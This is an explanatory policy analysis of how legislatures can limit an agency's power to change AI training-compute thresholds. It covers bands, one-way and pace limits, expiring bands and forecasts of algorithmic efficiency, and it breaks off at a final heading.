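# Limited authority to change AI compute thresholds: floors and ceilings, one-way changes, and notice to Congress

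## Compute thresholds and who may change them

A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a law on artificial intelligence (AI) applies to a model or its developer. California and New York use 10^26 operations, and the European Union uses 10^25. Legislators choose these numbers to cover "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, without burdening developers of other models.

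AI changes fast enough that any compute threshold may be wrong within a few years, so whoever sets one must also decide who may change it. A legislature can fix the threshold in the statute, so that only a new statute can change it. It can delegate fully, letting an agency set the threshold at any level that fits the statute's purpose. Or it can let the agency change the threshold within limits, which takes more drafting than either of the other options.

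### What the number counts

An operation is one elementary calculation on a chip, such as multiplying two numbers. Training mostly uses floating-point numbers, a computer format for fractions and very large values, so the unit is often written as FLOP, for floating-point operation. A compute threshold applies to the total number of operations over the whole training run. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed.

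The number 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full capacity. Reaching 10^26 operations would therefore take about 53,000 of these chips roughly ten weeks, and longer in practice, because no training run keeps every chip fully busy. They estimate that this much computation would cost roughly $70 million, assuming a rental price they acknowledge is optimistic.

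There is no standard way to count training compute. California's statute includes the computation a developer spends on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further rounds of training that adapt a finished model or reward it for good answers). Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial run, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% and that developers repeat it too often to measure each time. That advice is now dated, because reinforcement learning has become more important relative to the initial run, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Two laws with the same threshold of 10^26 operations can thus cover different models, and an agency that controls the counting rule can change which models a law covers without changing the threshold.

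### Why laws count operations

The case for counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model rests on a chain of correlations between computation and risk, which Heim and Koessler set out. More training computation tends to reduce a model's loss, the error in its predictions; researchers call the measured regularities scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability at real tasks, and greater ability tends to bring greater risk, because people can misuse the model for worse things and will rely on it in more settings where failure would have serious consequences. None of these correlations is perfect, and Heim and Koessler call the result a "very crude proxy" for risk.

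Compute thresholds are useful mainly because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), governments often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. A cloud company can also check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Thresholds are hard to game because, with a given set of algorithms, a developer who cuts computation to stay under the line gets a worse model. And since computation is expensive, a high threshold leaves out most start-ups and university groups.

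Compute thresholds face serious objections. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report on which California's legislature drew, advises against using training computation alone. Models that handle different kinds of data need very different amounts of it, better algorithms may require very frequent updates to the threshold, and training computation does not measure how widely people will use a model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compares the EU, US and UK regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to the computation a model uses after training, when it answers questions. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries many times. The researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls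 hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker expects too much of a compute threshold. They argue that it should serve as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine, and that closer testing should then determine what precautions a developer must take. This reply is good if crossing the threshold means paperwork, but weaker if it means needing a permit, because a false alarm then does far more harm.

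The duties that a compute threshold triggers therefore matter, and they vary. California's SB 53, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires every developer above the threshold of 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that bills in several other states are converging on the same duty to adopt and publish a safety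 framework. The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would bring federal oversight to the development of frontier models.

Raising a compute threshold narrows the law because fewer models exceed it, and lowering the threshold widens the law. This can be confusing because raising a standard usually means making it stricter. A change in the threshold can greatly affect how many models the law covers. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, cites counts by the research group Epoch AI, according to which at least 30 models had passed 10^25 operations by June 2025 and only a handful had passed 10^26.

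### Obsolescence, capture and overreach

A threshold can go wrong in three ways, and a drafter has to worry about all of them at once.

A compute threshold is obsolete when it no longer separates the models the legislature meant to cover from the rest. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its speed, but ordinary commercial machines soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly because it had become too low. An AI threshold could become too high or too low, since better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute, while cheaper chips let more developers exceed the threshold.

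Capture means the agency serves the firms it regulates, here by setting the threshold too high. For example, an agency run by former employees of the big AI companies might raise the threshold to 10^28 operations when the models Congress meant to cover take 10^27 to train.

An agency overreaches when it extends its authority beyond the law's purpose, here by setting the threshold too low. An agency with a mandate over frontier models might choose 10^23 and end up supervising university laboratories. Manufacturers accused the US Department of Energy of this kind of overreach when it defined "small electric motors" to include motors of up to three horsepower. They argued that anything above one horsepower was not small. A federal court sided with the department in 2011.

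Capture and overreach require somebody to misuse a power, but a threshold can become obsolete simply because time passes. A congressional committee may struggle to tell whether a threshold is too high because the agency has been captured or because it has not yet updated it.

### From a fixed number to full delegation

SB 53 fixes its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, and no official can change it, but the statute does require review. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and hear from industry, academics and the open-source community. It must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer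 know before training whether the law will apply. Where a federal definition exists, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as the statute's purposes allow.

The department then sends a report to the Legislature, and its role ends. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the statute as "designed to evolve" and presents the review as a response to the growing number of models that may cross the threshold. That description is generous, and an analysis for a California Assembly committee more accurately describes the department's role as offering guidance. If legislators ignore the advice, the threshold stays at 10^26 however badly it fits. The advisory role also limits the harm a captured department could do, since it could write a bad report but could not change the threshold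 itself.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, took nearly the opposite approach. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for coverage. Until the Secretary did so, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data (Federal Register, 2023). Companies developing covered models had to tell the federal government about their training plans, their protection of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour.

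That power covered more than the number, since Commerce could also have replaced operations with some other test. The updating clause set no minimum or maximum and did not restrict whether the threshold could move up or down. Heim and Koessler note that it also gave no details on how to update. *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a note from the law firm Covington, warned that agency discretion might expand the order's scope. An updating power that rests on an executive order is also weak because a president can end it at will, as President Trump did when he revoked the order in January 2025.

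The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a comparable power in its 2024 model bill. The bill would have created a new federal agency and given its administrator full power to revise the bill's technical thresholds by regulation. It sorted AI systems into tiers of concern, with the boundary of the lowest tier initially set at 10^24 operations, and required permits for systems of high concern. The next version added an exemption for developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, according to a Center for AI Policy (2025) announcement.

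The 2024 text leaned towards lowering thresholds, because it justified the power to revise them by the need to keep protecting against major security risks as algorithms improve. It also ordered a yearly check that the thresholds for high-concern systems were adequate. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the bill section by section in *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, thought the check should also cover whether each threshold was still necessary. Mowshowitz broadly supported giving the agency discretion but wanted Congress able to correct both overreach and "insider capture". To guard against capture, the bill said senior officials could not own AI stocks, have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. These rules don't limit how far officials can move a threshold.

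California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have split control of its thresholds between a state agency and the legislature. From 2027 the agency would have set the threshold for the number of operations used in training, but a model would also have had to cost more than $100 million to train, and only the legislature could have changed that sum. The agency could not have extended the law to models below that cost by lowering the compute threshold, except for expensive fine-tuned versions of models the law already covered.

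### Statutory and regulatory definitions

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, examines SB 1047 and the executive order and considers whether a definition belongs in a statute or in an agency's regulations. It argues that passing a bill is politically difficult but gives the definition democratic legitimacy and legal durability, since some challenges that could defeat a regulation are unavailable against an act of Congress. It also argues that agencies have specialist staff and can act faster, because amending a rule is far easier than amending a law. The supercomputer controls illustrate what happens when a definition isn't updated as machines improve.

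Agency rulemaking can still be slow, however. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, collect public comments and answer them, which the paper says can take from several months to several years. White House review of economically important rules typically adds several months. Congress can shorten or waive these steps by statute.

Regulations have also become easier to challenge in court. Judges had upheld the small-motors rule by deferring to the agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). The institute thinks an explicit grant of power to define a term should survive, but it is hard to decide how broad the grant should be. If Congress lets the agency adjust only the number of operations, the agency may be unable to respond when danger comes from models that need little training computation. If Congress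 grants much more, unelected officials decide whom to regulate, and opponents gain constitutional arguments against the statute or the rule.

The institute sees merit in combining the two, with a basic definition in the statute and a more detailed one that the agency keeps current. A drafter who takes that route still has to decide how far the agency may depart from the number Congress started with, and there are three main kinds of limit:

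- A floor and a ceiling fix the lowest and the highest number the agency may set, and leave it free to choose within the band between them.
- One-way authority lets the agency move the threshold in a single direction, up but never down if it is raise-only and down but never up if it is lower-only.
- A notice-and-wait rule delays a change until the agency has told Congress and a set number of days has passed, while the stricter approval requirement blocks the change unless Congress enacts a law approving it.

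## Working out which way the number needs to move

An agency that can only raise a threshold can't correct one that turns out to be too high, and lower-only authority has the opposite problem. A drafter who chooses either is therefore predicting how the right number will change, and should first work out which way it is likely to move and how fast.

Whether an outdated threshold should go up or down depends on the law's purpose. A law about capability needs a lower threshold each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A law meant only for the leading developers needs a higher one, because cheaper chips and growing budgets let more developers cross the old threshold.

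### Holding capability constant

Suppose a legislature picks a threshold T0 because it thinks models trained with that many operations are capable enough to need oversight. If developers need g times less compute each year to reach the same capability, the threshold that still matches that capability after t years is:

T(t) = T0 / g^t

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts g at about 6. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 operations would need to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year, 2.8 × 10^24 after two and 4.6 × 10^23 after three. The right threshold would halve in under five months, so even a short waiting period before a change takes effect would leave the threshold too high.

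To get this figure, Ho and colleagues first had to compare models from different years, which is hard because most tests become too easy for AI within months or a few years. They fitted a statistical model to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). It gives each AI model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

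They then had to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k log F + b

Here C is capability and F is the number of training operations. The slope k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, Ho and colleagues compared models within families that a developer had trained at different sizes using the same methods and data, so that mainly the compute differed. Only three families had enough data: Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. The average k was 0.168. With that value they calculated b for every other model, and found that among frontier models it rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

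The weak point is k, because it rests on three families of four models each. LLaMA 2 implies a fourfold yearly saving, LLaMA fivefold, and LLaMA 3.1 twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate was 9.

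The table applies some of these estimates to a starting threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Yearly saving (g) | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bottom of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 4 (LLaMA 2 only) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6 (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 9 (best algorithms) | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
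| 20 (LLaMA 3.1 only) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Except at the very bottom of the range, all of these estimates imply that the threshold should be lowered, but by very different amounts. After three years, the LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 figures lead to thresholds more than a hundredfold apart. The estimates are good evidence for giving an agency power to lower the threshold of a capability-based law, but not for writing "divide by six every year" into a statute.

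A constant g is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of saving at every scale, but note that it could be faster at 10^25 operations than at 10^21. The rate can also change over time. In their data, frontier capability improved by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, though these figures include the effects of compute as well as algorithms. If AI systems take over more of the research into algorithms, g may rise further.

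A more basic question is whether a legislature should want to hold capability constant at all. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations in October 2023. If that threshold represented a level of capability, the equivalent a little over three years later is about 4 × 10^23. Many models are that large. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably above 10^23 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025).

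Whether all those models need oversight depends on the danger they pose. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer because hundreds of others can do the same. But a model that finds software flaws may be less dangerous once defenders have equally good tools and have fixed the flaws those tools found. The pathogen danger is a reason to keep lowering the threshold according to the formula, while the software danger is a reason to stop lowering it at some point.

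This also makes overreach harder to recognise. At the central estimate, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to 10^23 in just under four years to keep up with the technology. An agency that chose 10^23 on the law's first day would cover far more than frontier models, but one that lowered the threshold to that level over four years might only have kept pace.

### Following the largest training runs

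If the law is meant for the developers with the largest training runs, the matching formula multiplies instead of dividing:

T(t) = T0 × h^t

Here h is the factor by which the compute of the largest runs grows each year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts it at 5 for frontier language models since 2020. On that trend, a threshold of 10^26 operations would need to rise to 5 × 10^26 after one year, 2.5 × 10^27 after two and about 1.3 × 10^28 after three.

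Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year since 2023. Multiplying the two gives the roughly fivefold annual growth in compute. If a legislature mainly wants to spare developers with small budgets, falling compute prices alone would require an agency to raise the threshold by about half every year to keep the cost of reaching it constant.

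With g at 6 and h at 5, the ratio between the thresholds the two formulas recommend grows by a factor of 30 each year and reaches 27,000 after three years. No band of reasonable width could include both thresholds, so a drafter can't leave the law's purpose vague and expect the agency's technical staff to find the right number.

The case for raising the threshold rests largely on how many models a fixed one would cover. Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. Its list stops in mid-2025, so the true number is now higher. The first model Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

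In May 2025 Epoch AI forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. A model counts as "notable" if it was state of the art, highly cited, widely used, expensive to train or historically important. Epoch AI projected the size of each year's largest training run, then assumed that other models' training runs would be distributed below it roughly as they have been in the past. The numbers depend heavily on investment and on how many companies stay near the frontier. The cautious scenario has about 10 models above 10^26 by 2027 and 61 by 2030, while the aggressive scenario has about 80 by 2027 and 528 by 2030.

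Epoch AI concludes that regulators would have to either oversee a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. It expects only about 11 notable models in 2030 to use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest training run. An agency that kept raising the threshold to a tenth of the largest run would therefore have few new models to oversee, and their number would grow by only about 11% a year.

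That forecast is 18 months old, and there are reasons to expect h to fall. Training runs have been lengthening by about 1.4 times a year, which has contributed around a third of the growth in compute. But runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the largest to reach that limit around 2027. The leading laboratories have also expanded faster than the world's supply of AI chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI argues that once they hold most of the supply, their growth will depend more on total chip production. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year.

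AI companies are not yet running short of money. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year. But these figures include much more than training. A company can spend four times as much on compute to serve more customers without making its largest training run any bigger.

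The largest training runs may already have fallen behind the trend of fivefold growth a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in early 2025, took 4.6 × 10^26 operations. At that rate of growth, the largest run of December 2026 would take almost 10^28. But David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, recently put leading models at roughly 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Sacks's figure is a round number, and Grok-3 was probably ahead of the trend when it came out. Still, if 10^27 is approximately right, an agency that had raised its threshold fivefold a year since early 2025 would have raised it much too far.

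### Frontier models below 10^26 operations

The formula for following the largest runs also assumes that the best models use the most compute. Evidence from Anthropic casts doubt on that assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 training operations, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high, and that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress.

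According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's figure includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. So the gap between these models and the threshold doesn't come from leaving out reinforcement learning. But Anthropic said only "most", and another participant in the discussion, Vladimir Nesov, points out that its statement is consistent with its largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26.

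California's threshold is thus already too high to cover some frontier models, a little over a year after SB 53 became law, and raising it would exclude more of them. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, cites Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, as saying that Anthropic regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 since June 2026. McCandlish also says that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules.

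The move from 10^26 to 10^25 fits the formula for constant capability fairly well. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a tenfold reduction takes about 15 months.

McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If that is right, 10^25 operations would produce a more capable model at Anthropic than at a less efficient competitor, so a single threshold that suits one would be too high or too low for the other.

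Kaplan's disclosure also makes the counts and forecasts of models above 10^26 less reliable. Most developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. When Epoch AI lacks details about a model's size or hardware, it often works backwards from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Qwen-2.5 72B used 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. An error of that size hardly affects a six-year trend, but it can easily change whether a law seems to cover a particular model.

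An agency should therefore not rely on public estimates when it decides how far to move a threshold. It needs compute figures from developers, including those whose models are somewhat below the current threshold. If only developers above the threshold have to report, the agency will learn that many models are approaching it from below much later than it learns that the largest models are growing.

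### Compute that the count leaves out

Even an exact count of training operations can be misleading, because a model can benefit from computation that happened outside its own training run.

Distillation is one way to make a smaller model more capable than it would have become alone. A developer trains a large model, then uses its outputs to train the smaller one. If the law counts only the compute used to train the smaller model, that model may fall far below the threshold even though the larger one was far above it. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.8 may have benefited from distillation from the larger Mythos 5, in which case part of the compute behind it went into training Mythos 5.

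Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of g because compute from other sources might distort the relationship between a model's capability and its final training run. Their figure of 6 therefore excludes the reduction in compute that developers get from distilling. If a law doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model, the threshold that matches a given capability may be falling faster than their figure implies.

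Developers also reuse models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it made its reasoning model R1 by further training an existing model, V3. Epoch AI counts the two as one because they share an initial training run, but warns that some laws may count every variant. If a legislature plans for 30 covered models based on Epoch AI's forecast, its agency could have to deal with many more. Reuse across companies is harder to handle. Suppose a small firm downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and adds a little training. Counting the original operations against the firm would give it the same duties as a frontier laboratory, but not counting them would let it add dangerous abilities without coming under the law.

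Longer reasoning uses more inference, the computation a model does after training, but in Ansari's illustration it cuts the training compute needed by a factor of 100. Better algorithms that cut training compute by a factor of 6 each year would take more than two and a half years to save as much. Inference also makes training compute harder for outsiders to estimate, and Epoch AI does not use benchmark scores to estimate the training compute of reasoning models.

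These are all reasons to lower the threshold in a capability-based law. But lowering it is crude, because it also brings in models that weren't distilled and don't reason at length. For distillation, a better response is to count some or all of the larger model's training compute towards the smaller model's total. For reuse, the statute can specify how much additional training makes a company responsible for a model. Inference has no equally simple fix, because a developer doesn't know before training how much computation its users will run.

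### Capability or leading developers

The current dispute over 10^25 is partly about what the law is for. Sacks says this threshold is about 100 times below the leading models and could impose costs on smaller developers, giving richer laboratories an advantage. In October he wrote that a draft federal bill using the same number "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That forecast is exaggerated, but the number of models above a fixed threshold of 10^25 will keep growing. McCandlish is also right that frontier models need less compute than they used to, so a threshold high enough to satisfy Sacks would leave out some of the most capable models in the world.

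If a law is aimed at a level of capability, the threshold needs to come down, and the main uncertainty is how quickly. If it is aimed at the developers with the largest training runs, the threshold needs to go up, probably by less than the historical factor of five a year. The direction is much less clear if the law is aimed at "leading developers" in the sense of those with the most capable models. In that case, the drafter can't assume that authority only to raise the threshold will be enough, because Anthropic has already released frontier models below 10^26.

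Statutes often mix these aims. SB 53 regulates "frontier" developers, which suggests a group defined relative to other developers and is a reason to raise the threshold over time. But it defines catastrophic risk by fixed amounts of harm, and a model that can contribute to that much harm remains dangerous after better models overtake it. That definition is a reason to lower the threshold over time.

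A statute could use a compute threshold to identify capable models and a separate revenue test to limit the heaviest duties to larger companies, as SB 53 does with its duty to publish a safety framework. An agency could then lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve without imposing those duties on start-ups. The lighter duties would still apply to start-ups, so the drafter would have to decide whether a small company with a capable model should bear even those.

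## Setting a floor and a ceiling

A band clause can be one sentence long: "The Secretary may by rule set the compute threshold at any number of operations not less than 10^25 and not more than 10^27." The statute also needs a starting number, say 10^26, which applies until the agency changes it. It should also fix how operations are counted. Otherwise the agency could keep the official number within the band but change the counting method, and so change the law's reach by more than the band allows.

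The ceiling limits regulatory capture, because even an agency that grows close to the big developers can't raise the threshold above 10^27 operations. A model that took 2 × 10^27 operations is therefore always covered by the law. The floor limits overreach by preventing the agency from lowering the threshold far enough to cover a university model that took 10^23.

A ceiling only helps if it is lower than the training compute of the models the law is meant to cover, and it is easy to set one too high. If Sacks is right that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, an agency that raised the threshold to a ceiling of 10^27, ten times the number in SB 53, would exempt almost every model in the world. Even a threshold of 10^26 would exempt most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. In a law about capability, the ceiling should probably be no higher than the starting threshold.

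### How wide a band has to be

Suppose the right threshold starts at the ceiling and falls by a factor of g each year. For the band to contain it for t years, the ceiling divided by the floor must be at least:

W = g^t

The central estimate of g for a law that holds capability constant is 6, which makes W 216 for three years and 7,776 for five. The table shows the floors that follow from a ceiling of 10^26. The last column gives costs scaled down from Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, so the true costs are somewhat higher.

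| Years the band must last | Width | Floor (operations) | Cost of a training run at the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.7 × 10^25 | $12 million |
| 2 | 36 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $1.9 million |
| 3 | 216 | 4.6 × 10^23 | $320,000 |
| 5 | 7,776 | 1.3 × 10^22 | $9,000 |

Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, is below the one-year floor but above the two-year floor. At least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 operations by May 2025, and the three-year floor is less than five times that level. The five-year floor is lower than the compute at which language models began to do arithmetic. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts the jump to well above chance at 2 × 10^22 operations. Seven of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example could reach the five-year floor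 in ten weeks.

The five-year floor of 1.3 × 10^22 operations is meant for the fifth year, when a model trained with that much compute should match one that takes 10^26 operations today. But a clause that sets only a floor and a ceiling doesn't stop the agency from lowering the threshold that far in the first month.

The same width also leaves room for capture. Call the ceiling C, the floor F and the right threshold at any moment R. The agency can set the threshold up to C/R times too high or R/F times too low, and the two multiply to the width of the band:

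(C/R) × (R/F) = C/F = W

A band wide enough to last restrains the agency very little. On the first day of the three-year band, the agency can overreach by setting the threshold 216 times too low, but it can't set it too high. As R falls, the risk shifts from overreach to capture. After three years the agency can no longer set the threshold too low, but the original 10^26 is 216 times too high, and a captured agency can keep it there without issuing a rule.

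Uncertainty about how fast compute needs will fall is a reason to set an even wider band. A band whose ceiling is 216 times its floor would last nearly four years if compute needs fell fourfold a year, but less than two years if they fell twentyfold. For the band to last three years at the twentyfold rate, the ceiling would have to be 8,000 times the floor.

Ceilings pose the same problem in laws aimed at the largest training runs. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, as it has historically, a ceiling would have to be 125 times the starting threshold to last three years and 3,125 times to last five. For a threshold that starts at 10^26, the three-year ceiling would be 1.3 × 10^28. That is more than ten times Sacks's figure for today's leading models, so an agency could exempt all of them on the first day by raising the threshold to the ceiling.

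### Bank reserves, a band that lasted

A narrow band can last for decades if the right number hardly changes. From 1980, US law let the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the country's central bank, decide what share of their checking deposits banks had to hold in reserve. For deposits above a small initial amount, the ratio started at 12 percent, and the Fed could set it between 8 and 14 percent. The top of that band was 1.75 times the bottom. A compute band of the same width would last less than four months if the right threshold changed sixfold each year.

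A higher reserve ratio places a heavier burden on banks, so the lower limit restricted how lenient the Fed could be, as a ceiling on a compute threshold does for a regulator. Congress removed the lower limit in a 2006 act, and the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Bank Reserves* (2021) show that the change took effect in October 2008. The Fed could then set the ratio at zero. It did so on March 26, 2020, according to the Federal Reserve's *Reserve Requirements*.

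The Federal Reserve (2020) explained the cut mainly by saying that reserve requirements no longer mattered much, because it had moved to a way of running monetary policy in which banks hold ample reserves anyway. It also said the cut would support lending, which somebody worried about capture might see as a gift to the banks. If the main explanation is right, the requirement had become obsolete, and the old 8 percent minimum would have forced the Fed to keep it.

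The reserve statute also has an emergency exception that drafters of AI laws could copy. If at least five members of the Fed's Board find that extraordinary circumstances require it, the Board can go outside the limits for up to 180 days. It must consult the relevant committees of Congress first and report its reasons afterwards, and each extension of up to 180 days requires another vote of at least five members. The right compute threshold falls by a factor of about 2.4 in 180 days, so an exception of this length would give Congress a little time to move an outdated floor. But the reserve statute doesn't limit the number of extensions. Under the same clause in an AI law, an agency could ignore the band for years if five members kept voting to extend the exception, so drafters should probably allow only one or two extensions.

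### Limits on the size and pace of changes

A wide band would be less dangerous if the agency couldn't cross it in one move. If no single change could exceed a factor of ten, an agency starting at the top of the five-year band (1.3 × 10^22 to 10^26) could go no lower than 10^25 in its first rule, and would need four rules to reach the floor. Each rule would give opponents a chance to comment and sue, and Congress a chance to notice.

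The limit on each change has to suit how fast the agency can make rules. If a rule takes 18 months, the right threshold falls by a factor of nearly 15 in that time, so under a tenfold limit the actual threshold would end up further above the right level with every rule. A threefold limit would require a new rule about every seven months to keep up. If Congress waives the usual rulemaking steps so that the agency can act quickly, even a tenfold limit would hardly restrain the agency, because it could issue four tenfold cuts in a month.

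Limiting the total change over a year is safer. But if the clause allows a tenfold change "in any calendar year", the agency can make one tenfold cut in December and another in January, lowering the threshold a hundredfold within weeks. A better clause forbids the agency to set the threshold below a tenth of the one in force twelve months earlier.

Under that clause, an agency determined to overreach could cut the threshold to 10^25 on the first day, 10^24 a year later and 10^23 a year after that. Just after the third cut, the threshold would be about 28 times too low, because the right threshold would have fallen to 2.8 × 10^24. That is a large error, but without the clause, the five-year band would let the agency set the threshold 7,776 times too low on the first day.

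The yearly limit also slows down an honest agency trying to correct a mistake. Suppose the agency does nothing for two years, perhaps because it has no staff, and a threshold of 10^26 becomes 36 times too high. A tenfold cut still leaves the threshold 3.6 times too high, and the agency needs three more years of tenfold cuts to catch up. If it could carry over its unused allowance, it could make the whole correction at once. The drafter might cap the carry-over at one year, which would allow a hundredfold cut after a year of inaction.

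If the yearly limit is smaller than the true drift, the threshold falls behind even when the agency makes the largest change allowed each year. After three years, it would be 3.4 times too high with a fourfold limit and a sixfold drift, and eight times too high with a tenfold limit and a twentyfold drift.

The limit can differ by direction. A drafter could allow tenfold cuts but hold increases to a factor of two. In a law about capability, the right threshold is falling, so even doubling the number leaves it 12 times too high by the end of the year. However, a limit on changes has no effect on a captured agency that leaves the number alone.

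### Bands that expire

Congress can also keep the band narrow and replace it often. For example, it could set a band from 2.8 × 10^24 to 10^26 that expires after two years. If the drift is sixfold, the agency's threshold can never be more than 36 times too high or too low while the band is in force. When the band expires, Congress reviews the evidence and enacts a new one, perhaps from 8 × 10^22 to 2.8 × 10^24.

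This works only if Congress acts on time, so the statute has to specify what happens if it doesn't. If the threshold goes back to 10^26, it will be 36 times too high on the day the band expires and 216 times too high a year later, so developers who dislike the law would gain by blocking the renewal. If the agency's last number stays in force instead, it will be only six times too high after a year, assuming it was right when the band expired. Congress could also remove the floor on expiry and keep the ceiling. That would give developers a reason to support a new band, but it would also give an agency that wants to overreach a reason to hope for a lapse.

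Congress has managed repeated renewals before. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Bank Reserves* record that a 1966 act on interest-rate controls had a section setting termination dates. Congress amended that section 13 times between 1967 and 1978 and repealed it in 1980. Two of the amendments came within seven weeks in 1971, and another two within six weeks in 1973, which looks more like buying time than careful review. A band for AI could be renewed in a bill that Congress passes every year, such as the defence authorisation act, but it would then compete for attention with everything else in that bill.

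### Bounds set by formula

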